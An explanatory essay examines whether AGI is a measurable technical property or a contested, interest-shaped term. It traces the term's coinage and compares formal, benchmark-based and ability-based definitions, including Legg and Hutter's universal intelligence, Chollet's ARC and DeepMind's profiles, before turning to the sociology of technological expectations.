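# Is AGI a fixed technical target or a meaning set by the people who pursue it?

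## Where the term AGI came from and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, an AI system with human-level ability across most or all cognitive tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one kind of job and cannot apply its skill to another. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they intend to build AGI, but neither the companies nor their critics agree on what would count as having built it.

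Advances in AI have not settled what AGI means. In September 2026, as OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent, the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked several researchers what they took the word to mean. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said AGI arrived with the first large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness said a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. The two could probably agree on a description of what today's models do, but they disagree about which part of that description determines whether a model is “general”.

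### From “strong AI” to AGI

The ambition to build AGI is much older than the term. The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the definitions, begins with Alan Turing, who in 1947 described machines that could do any job done by a human computer (then a person who calculated for a living). In 1955 John McCarthy proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College on simulating human intelligence. Most of the research that followed addressed one task at a time. By the 1990s, talking about thinking machines hurt a researcher's reputation. Ben Goertzel, who kept talking about them, told Musser that “people thought you were a nutcase”.

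Those who kept the ambition had two main names for it. "Strong AI" was ambiguous, because the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for machines with broad human-level ability, while the philosopher John Searle had used it for the claim that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "Human-level AI", the phrase that McCarthy and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson preferred, avoided that philosophical question but measured machines against people, and Goertzel has called the human level "an arbitrary point". Nilsson proposed making the comparison by counting the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

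The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. He cared that they could do the work of human brains, from running a factory to planning a battle, because a country's arms production could then run without people.

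Nobody seems to have picked up the phrase, and five years later a second group came up with it independently. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that he thought the title too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

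In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, a 2011 blog post, Goertzel recalled that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. He had ruled out "strong AI" partly because of Searle and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is a dismissive label for a chess computer like Deep Blue. He also criticized each word of the new name. For instance, no real system is totally general, and Legg had helped collect more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The phrase was in circulation by August 2002, when Voss (2002) used it in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the book then titled *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

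This group meant something different by the phrase from Gubrud, who had asked only whether a machine could do the job. Peter Voss saw the core of general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Goertzel's loose definition, which *agi (disambiguation)* quotes, includes a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve problems that the system had not encountered when it was built. The term therefore had at least two meanings before any large company adopted it, so there was no single original meaning from which later users strayed.

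Springer published the book as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel's post gives the year as 2005, but IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularizing of the term to 2007. A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, grew into an annual conference from 2008, and at the 2009 meeting Goertzel met Gubrud, whose paper he had learned about only later. Legg went on to cofound DeepMind, now part of Google, where he is Chief AGI Scientist. OpenAI put the term at the center of its charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018.

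### The charter definition and a cognitive one

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means “highly autonomous systems” that can “outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gives a typical cognitive definition in its overview *AGI*, which describes AGI as a hypothetical system at least as capable as people “across the vast majority of cognitive tasks”.

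The two definitions sound alike but differ in almost every part. OpenAI's definition covers work, which on a plain reading includes plumbing and nursing, while the cognitive definition leaves out manual skill. OpenAI's requires AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform people, while the cognitive definition only requires it to match them. The cognitive definition has no condition about autonomy, so a system that needed a person to set up every step could still meet it.

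Organizations also vary their own wording. METR gives the cognitive definition but uses another for the rest of its overview, under which AGI can take over nearly all non-physical work at an expert's level, including projects that last months. That requires much more than matching people at most tasks. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”, a definition that doesn't mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), by 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was rewriting the company's principles with less about a future AGI and more about the present.

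### Concept, operational definition, benchmark, forecast

Much of the argument about AGI goes wrong because people confuse four different things. One is a *concept*, the general idea that a word stands for. The charter sentence and Gubrud's description each express one. Concepts can be vague and still useful, and no experiment can refute one.

An *operational definition* also specifies a test and the level a system must reach to pass. Nilsson's idea would become one if somebody listed the jobs, defined “acceptably” and specified the fraction. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage came closer when they proposed ten very different tasks and required a system to succeed at eight. But they offered success only as strong evidence for the “G” in AGI, which is a weaker claim than a definition. An operational definition can be clear and still miss the concept, as when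 a system passes every item on the list but people who watch it work remain unconvinced that it is AGI.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To use its score as a test for AGI, someone has to set a threshold and argue that the tasks represent the concept. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it has to work out the goal for itself. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, the nonprofit behind the AGI conference, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns against treating even saturation (scores too high to distinguish the leading systems) as proof of AGI.

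A *forecast* is a claim about when some system will meet a threshold, so it depends on all the choices made in setting that threshold. If one person expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2040, they may disagree about the pace of research, or they may agree about the pace but have different thresholds in mind. A reader cannot tell which from the dates alone.

The claim “This model has beaten that benchmark, so it is AGI” goes from a score to a concept without an operational definition to connect them. The forecast “AGI by 2030” gives a date for reaching AGI but no threshold for what would count. AGI Society found “no generally accepted empirical test for AGI”, which makes both omissions easy.

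### One system and two verdicts

People can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In an invented example, a system called Ledger works without supervision and outperforms people in the jobs that earn 60 percent of all wages. But it cannot learn anything permanently. It loses whatever a user teaches it within a day, so its owners load it with notes every morning. On a list of ten cognitive abilities, Ledger matches a typical adult in eight, but it fails at long-term learning and at finding its way around an unfamiliar building.

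Now take two operational definitions:

- The *wage definition*: a system is AGI if, unaided, it outperforms people at work that earns more than half of all wages.
- The *ability definition*: a system is AGI if it matches a typical adult in at least nine of the ten listed abilities.

Ledger is AGI by the wage definition, since its 60 percent exceeds the required 50, but not by the ability definition, since it has only eight of the nine required abilities. Two engineers could agree on these results and still disagree about whether Ledger is AGI, and repeating the tests would not settle the matter. They would have to argue about which definition suits the purpose. A labor ministry worried about jobs has reason to care about the wages, while someone who studies minds will care more about the missing memory.

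Neither definition is simply stricter than the other. Another system might match a typical adult in all ten abilities but never do any job as well as a trained professional. It would be AGI by the ability definition and fail the wage definition completely. The two definitions are certain to agree only about a system that can do almost nothing or one that is far better than people at everything. Between those extremes they can disagree in either direction, and the choice of definition may matter a great deal. Until April 2026, for example, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied rights and payments to the arrival of AGI.

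### What “fixed” and “moving” mean

A target is fixed if someone can write down its conditions before anyone knows the results, and if those conditions do not change with the results, with who applies them, or with anyone's interests.

A definition can keep the same words without fixing a target. The charter definition dates from 2018, but whoever applies it must still decide how much is "most", whether to count jobs or wages, and which country and year to use. The year matters because if software makes translation nearly free, translation stops being a large part of economically valuable work, and a system that excels at it gets less credit than before. Employees of OpenAI and of a rival could both apply the charter in good faith and reach opposite answers. The wage definition in the Ledger case leaves them far less room to disagree, provided its author also named the country, the year and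 the wage statistics.

The target for AGI can move farther away or closer. Musser describes an older habit in the field of redrawing the boundary between machine and human after each advance, in chess and then in Go, to keep the two apart. This keeps AGI out of reach however good the systems get. The leading laboratories, he writes, have lately been trying to collapse the distinction. That can bring AGI closer without any change in the systems. Researchers have a good reason to replace a test if they find that a system can pass it by memorizing answers. But to outsiders, this can look the same as replacing a test because the researchers didn't want the system that passed it to count.

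A word's meaning can also change while each precise definition of it stays the same. Anyone can still ask whether a system meets the conditions Gubrud wrote down in 1997, but the conditions people have in mind when they use the word can change. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, an intellect well beyond the human level, or something about consciousness.

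The use of “superintelligence” has also changed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to use the word in place of “artificial intelligence”. The order applied the word to something else without making the departments' software more capable or changing the older definition, an intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. When somebody complains that “the definition of AGI keeps changing”, someone may have rewritten a set of conditions, or speakers may have switched from one set to another.

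### Three views

Some researchers hold that AGI is a scientific property that people can define and measure like any other, and that they disagree about it now because the tests are unfinished. Critics such as Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reply that laboratories, investors and researchers set and revise the term's meaning, mostly in ways that suit them economically. Others regard AGI as a contested concept, which competent speakers will keep disputing because they use it to evaluate systems as well as describe them. They would have people either openly agree on a definition or stop using the term.

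## The case that AGI can be defined and measured

People who hold the technical view accept that many others use the word AGI loosely, but they think it refers to a real property. Since 2007 they have proposed several quite different definitions of that property. The definitions differ most over whether machine intelligence should be measured against human intelligence.

### A clear idea without an agreed test

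In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus writes that the definition of AGI has been "reasonably clear" for a long time. In May 2023 he described AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He reports that Goertzel and Legg approved this wording and that Voss was content with it. These are three of the people with the best claim to have coined the term, and they accepted the same definition even though Goertzel's own had also required some self-understanding. Marcus blames the confusion on people who redefined the word later, and he says he has not changed his own standard.

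Marcus's tests have changed, though. In 2023 he and Ernest Davis proposed concrete ones, such as following the plot of a film or working as a competent cook in any kitchen. He also coauthored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose definition deliberately leaves out motor skills, so a machine could get full marks on it and still fail the cooking test. The same paper calls the term AGI “frustratingly nebulous”.

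Marcus may well be right that the concept is clear. But a machine could pass one of the two sets of tests he has supported and fail the other, so the technical view also needs an operational definition.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to turn intelligence into a formula that does not mention people. They condensed the definitions they had collected into one sentence: intelligence “measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments”. They then gave each part of the sentence a mathematical meaning.

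An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far. An *environment* is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins land, and gets a dollar if the guess was right. Nobody explains the goal to the agent. It has to work out what pays, as a dog does when its trainer hands out treats. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this form. An agent's universal intelligence is then

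$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its score.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, chance events included, and that never pay out more than 1 in total. $\mu$ is any one of them.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
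- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.

An agent therefore scores many points for doing well in simple environments and very few for any single complicated one. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. On intelligence tests the correct answer is 10, and Legg and Hutter conclude that a preference for simple explanations is part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging an agent by its decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor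 as a reason for the weights.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it earns some reward in almost every environment. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The score depends only on an agent's results, and Legg and Hutter write that they would not care if the agent looked up its answers in a gigantic table.

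However, the formula doesn't mark any point on its scale as AGI. Marking the human score would not help, because nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspect it might not be very high, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because nobody can calculate $K$. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which is which. A researcher can keep finding shorter descriptions without ever knowing whether one is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure “only asymptotically computable” for this reason, and try to build a practical test that approximates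 it. One way is to generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length.

Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against their definition. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no regularity, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing a list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the strong definition and look for better tests. This is a good answer to the objection that a property must be unreal if its tests are imperfect. But it works only if the definition is settled, and theirs has a gap.

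### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore assumes a fixed *reference machine*, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a translator added to the program, so switching machines changes $K$ by no more than the length of the translator. That change is harmless for many purposes, but $K$ is in the formula's exponent, so a difference of seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128.

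In an invented example, two agents face only three environments. Agent A is adaptable, and agent B is good only at a chess-like game.

| Environment | Length (weight) on machine 1 | Length (weight) on machine 2 | Reward to A | Reward to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 bits (1/8) | 10 bits (1/1024) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Small maze | 5 bits (1/32) | 5 bits (1/32) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess-like game | 10 bits (1/1024) | 3 bits (1/8) | 0 | 1.0 |

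On machine 1, A scores about 0.119 and B about 0.017, so A is about seven times as intelligent. On machine 2, which happens to have a very short command for the chess-like game, A scores about 0.020 and B about 0.128, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any behavior a computer could carry out, some reference machine gives an intelligence score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even for an agent that does nothing.

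Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI, a supposedly perfect agent, can score almost nothing on the measure. They take the version of AIXI that is optimal for one reference machine and note its first action. They then construct an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to the maximum reward forever. Finally, they choose a new reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. They conclude that the measure is “entirely subjective”.

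A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by studying how easily machines can simulate each other, but his procedure has no stable answer. Although one could allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, somebody would still have to choose the standard.

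This only partly weakens the idea of a fixed target. If researchers specify a reference machine in advance, every agent has a definite score, whoever does the measuring. But the choice of machine is a convention, and Legg and Hutter had hoped that the theory of computation would make such a convention unnecessary.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to the usual practice of judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks. He argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game with a good move for each, and responds to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it could beat any human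 player, but it would have learned almost nothing that carries over to another game.

His main real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula for a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is, in slightly simplified notation,

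$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. The important part is the fraction. $P$ is priors, the share of the solution the system already contains at the start. $E$ is experience, the relevant new information it receives during training. $GD$ is generalization difficulty, how much of the solution is still missing given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

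Suppose two systems solve the same task with identical test scores. Both have a generalization difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs experience of 0.9, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6. By Chollet's measure, the first system, which learns faster, is more than three times as intelligent on that task. If the test only repeats what came up in training, generalization difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the total, however well the system does.

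For this reason, high scores achieved through extensive training are weak evidence. Both a fast learner and a system with a huge store of examples can achieve them, and the score alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Chollet also uses this point to explain why people stop being impressed by chess programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been able to learn it, and could probably have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a machine built to play chess. On this account, critics who stopped calling machines “intelligent” after Deep Blue's victory had noticed that chess was a poor test for machines.

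Chollet's formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. As a more practical alternative, he recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge to see which needs less experience to reach a given level on the same tasks. His test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles made of colored grids. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge people have from infancy, such as that objects persist and that small numbers of things can be counted.

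The latest version measures efficiency more directly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system beats the benchmark if it needs no more actions than people do to solve environments it has never seen. Counting actions makes people and machines comparable, but it leaves out what the system learned before the test, which is most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. The designers rely on the environments being new enough that this earlier learning doesn't matter. Systems with similar accuracy can also have very different computing costs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, found that the efficiency of such systems differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

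*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring talent for that class. This objection applies more to ARC than to Chollet's formula, which works with any set of tasks an evaluator chooses. But the evaluator still has to choose, and Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another “entirely subjective”. He also says his definition is meant to be useful and is not the one true definition.

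### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a simpler scheme called *Levels of AGI*. They modeled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It separates performance (how well a system does compared with people) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do).

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the performance thresholds. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The Go-playing system AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso, while the general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI.

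To reach a level in the general column, a system has to meet that level's threshold on most tasks. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on 40 percent of tasks, the 60th on another 30 percent, and the 20th on the rest would be Competent, because it is at or above the 50th percentile on 70 percent of tasks. Its 99th-percentile results would not earn it a higher level, because they cover less than half of the tasks. Physical skills add to generality in this scheme but are not necessary, and autonomy has a separate scale. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

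The two axes are an improvement on simply asking whether a system is AGI. They let people say that one system is deeper and another broader, and disagree about which matters more. But the generality axis has only two positions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized the scheme for this and proposed five degrees of generality instead. A bigger practical problem was that a percentile requires a list of tasks and a measured sample of people, and Morris and her colleagues left both to a future benchmark.

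### A score from ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues did supply a list. They count an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They take their account of what such an adult can do from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which sorts human mental abilities into a hierarchy of broad and narrow ones. Psychologists built the theory by factor analysis. They gave large numbers of people many different tests, looked at which results tended to rise and fall together, and inferred that the tests in each cluster draw on a common ability.

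Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from this theory. Three involve memory: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, auditory processing and visual processing. Each of the ten counts for 10 percent of the total, and 100 percent means AGI. Each ability has parts with their own weights. In reasoning, for example, finding the rule behind a pattern counts for 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs for 2 each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules for 1 each. In long-term memory storage, linking new pieces of information counts for 4 points, remembering the gist of stories and events for 3, and exact recall for 3.

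Hendrycks and his coauthors describe each task, give examples, and let anyone grade a system by whatever tests are best at the time, rather than providing a dataset with an automatic score. They argue that this will last longer than a fixed benchmark, which developers can train for. The drawback, which they accept, is that two honest graders could publish different scores for the same system. They graded GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent.

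Equal weights look arbitrary, since planning is worth 1 point and so is reacting quickly to a single signal. The team admits that other schemes could be reasonable. But as long as every item has some weight, the choice of weights doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because the threshold is 100 percent and a system has to pass everything to reach it.

The weights affect how far away AGI appears to be. If all ten abilities count equally, a system that is perfect except for having no long-term memory storage would score 90 percent. If memory storage counted for 30 percent, the same system would score 70. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten results.

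One reason Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately, and not whole jobs, is that a system can do a job while working around an ability it lacks. A system with no lasting memory can rely on its users to supply documents every time, and one that often misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds “capability contortions” and think they create an illusion of generality. Any workaround that earned the reward would count in full under Legg and Hutter's measure. The two groups therefore disagree about whether intelligence means having the human list of abilities or only getting results.

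### Profiles in place of a score

Google DeepMind's most recent framework tries to combine a list of abilities with a sound comparison to people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that earlier attempts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Legg, who helped design a measure with no reference to people nearly two decades before, is also a coauthor of this paper.

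Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. The list overlaps with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll one but differs considerably. For instance, mathematics is not a separate faculty, and speed is measured alongside the faculties.

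The evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

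Burnell and colleagues say a system that falls behind people in any faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence. But they say even a system whose profile puts it in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do. They don't name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI. They also ask evaluators to report how uncertain each result is, because a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to test and AI systems can give very different answers to the same question.

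Much of the proposed measure of AGI did not exist when Burnell and Kelly (2026) described it. Their announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, named five faculties for which good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes to outside researchers who designed tests for these faculties.

### The argument from temperature

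None of these definitions has won general agreement. A defender of the technical view can answer that this is normal in a young science, and that temperature had the same problem. As the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), people first judged temperature by touch. They then built glass tubes in which air or liquid expanded as it warmed, and trusted the readings because they mostly matched what people felt. Before long, people trusted the readings over touch. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but the readings showed that its temperature hardly changes.

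To put numbers on the tubes, experimenters needed *fixed points*, things that are always at the same temperature. They tried body heat, melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water seemed more reliable, but its temperature varied with the air pressure, the vessel and how much air the water contained. In the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended using the steam above the water instead. Even then, mercury, alcohol and air thermometers could give the same readings at the freezing and boiling points but different readings in between.

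In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose among types of thermometer without a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of one type still agreed with each other when he built them differently, and air thermometers did best. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then gave temperature a theoretical definition that did not depend on any particular substance. Scientists did not have to know what temperature was before they measured it. Chang argues that they can use a poor standard to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

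Burnell and colleagues have a similar view of AGI. They call their list of faculties a starting point and expect the science to be “iterative in nature”. Legg and Hutter's approach fits the history of temperature less well, because they wanted to define the concept first and improve only the tests, whereas the concept of temperature changed along with the instruments.

The history of thermometry shows that people can disagree about what a thing is and still measure something real. But thermometry is a case where the effort succeeded. In 1700 nobody could be sure that the different thermometers all measured one quantity, and it took a century and a half of experiments to find out.

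### What could serve as fixed points

A fixed point has to be the same whoever measures it, and recognizable without the instrument being calibrated. Anyone can see that water is boiling without knowing its temperature. A similar fixed point for intelligence is harder to find.

Universal intelligence has two candidates for fixed points on its scale. Leike and Hutter mention that a suitably symmetric choice of weights gives an agent that acts at random a score of exactly one half, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Both points are exact, and neither depends on people. Nobody can build AIXI, but that alone doesn't rule it out, since nobody can cool anything to absolute zero either. However, physicists have a theory that connects absolute zero to laboratory readings, and no comparable theory connects AIXI to the scores of actual systems. Both points also depend on the reference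 machine.

The ends of a benchmark's scale, 0 and 100 percent, can't serve as reference points for measuring AGI because they describe the test rather than the system. A model that gets every question right may be slightly more capable than the hardest questions require, or far more capable.

That leaves human performance, which Hendrycks, Burnell, Morris and the designers of ARC all use in some form. Researchers can measure it without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. But like body heat, it varies from person to person and from place to place, which makes it a less stable reference point than boiling water. Legg and Hutter recount that when Lewis Terman adapted Alfred Binet's French intelligence test for American children, the French age norms did not fit them, and he had to revise the test. Researchers can deal with this variation by specifying the sample, as Burnell and colleagues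 do. This gives them a usable standard, but only for a particular population at a particular time.

A more basic difference is that temperature has a natural order. When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, whether or not anyone has measured them. Nothing similar ranks two AI systems when one reasons better and the other remembers better. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence for a common factor, from studies in which many abilities of AI systems rose together with the amount of computation used in training. But their own results showed systems that were excellent at mathematics and had no long-term memory. Researchers can find out whether Regnault's kind of check works for AI by testing whether separately built tests of the same ability give consistent results for the same system.

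### Taking people as the standard

Chollet argues that a human standard is necessary as well as convenient. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is general in the same limited way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore calls it “conceptually unsound” to pursue AGI in an absolute sense. He thinks researchers can instead pursue a machine that learns the range of things people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

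This gives the technical view a describable target, but the word "human" still leaves a lot to decide, because a typical adult is not typical at everything. If AGI required a system to beat the median person in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, most people would not meet the standard themselves. Each person has an even chance of beating the median in any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass all ten tests. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so more would pass, but still fewer than half. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a score of 100 percent on their own test represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which a college degree does not guarantee. Under either test, a machine could fail to count as generally intelligent even if it was more able overall than most of the people who took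 it.

Tools also make AGI harder to measure. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if the system can search the internet, a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching. Their partial solution is to give the human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also changes the standard from what people can do unaided to what they can do with those tools.

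A human standard also leaves out whatever people cannot do. Some AI systems sense distances with lasers or produce an image directly, and Burnell and colleagues admit that their list does not properly cover abilities that people lack. A machine with many such abilities, however useful or dangerous, would not be AGI by a strict human standard if it fell below the human median in social cognition.

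## The case that AGI is a narrative, and the sociology of expectations behind it

People who hold the technical view expect better tests to settle what AGI is. Critics who regard AGI as a narrative point out that companies have raised money for it, recruited people to build it and lobbied governments about it without first agreeing on what it was. These critics think the lack of a definition helped the companies.

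Their argument draws on the sociology of expectations, the study of how claims about a technology's future affect funding, work and policy in the present. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this approach as looking "at" the future instead of "into" it. Sociologists who work this way study who made a prediction, who acted on it and what they did, rather than whether it will come true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is concerned with how promises about a technology can attract the investment, skilled people and legitimacy that make it more likely to arrive.

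### How a promise becomes a requirement

*Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) follows promises at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Its central claim is that people turn promises into requirements.

The process starts when somebody says that a technology is possible and will matter. Saying so takes little effort, but if other people find the claim credible, they have a reason to take notice. Funders put in money and researchers move into the field. The promise then helps protect the work, because a manager who has to explain why a project has produced nothing yet can point to what everyone expects it to produce. Van Lente found that expectations at AKZO both shaped what the researchers worked on and protected their project.

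By this time other people have made plans that depend on the promise. Suppliers prepare parts, and rivals start programs in case the promise comes true. The researchers now have to deliver what they had only said was possible, and even people who never believed them have to respond. For example, after Japan proposed its high-definition television system as a world standard in 1986, European companies and governments paid for a competing one. They did so because they risked being left out, and they didn't need to be sure that viewers wanted sharper pictures.

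In 1998 van Lente and Arie Rip described expectations as "prospective structures" that people fill in by acting. In roughly the same way, a conference program describes talks that do not exist yet, but once the organizers send it out, the speakers have to write them. Joly and Le Renard (2021) similarly write that promises make a new technology look necessary, coordinate the people who expect it, and set its development on a particular path.

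A promise lasts longer if nobody can say exactly what would break it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on later work by van Lente and others to contrast broad technologies with narrow ones such as insulin. If a company promises an insulin that works for a week and it works for only two days, everyone can see that the company failed. The promoters of a broader technology can drop one application and talk about another. They can also win over people who want different things, such as an investor interested in profits and a general interested in weapons.

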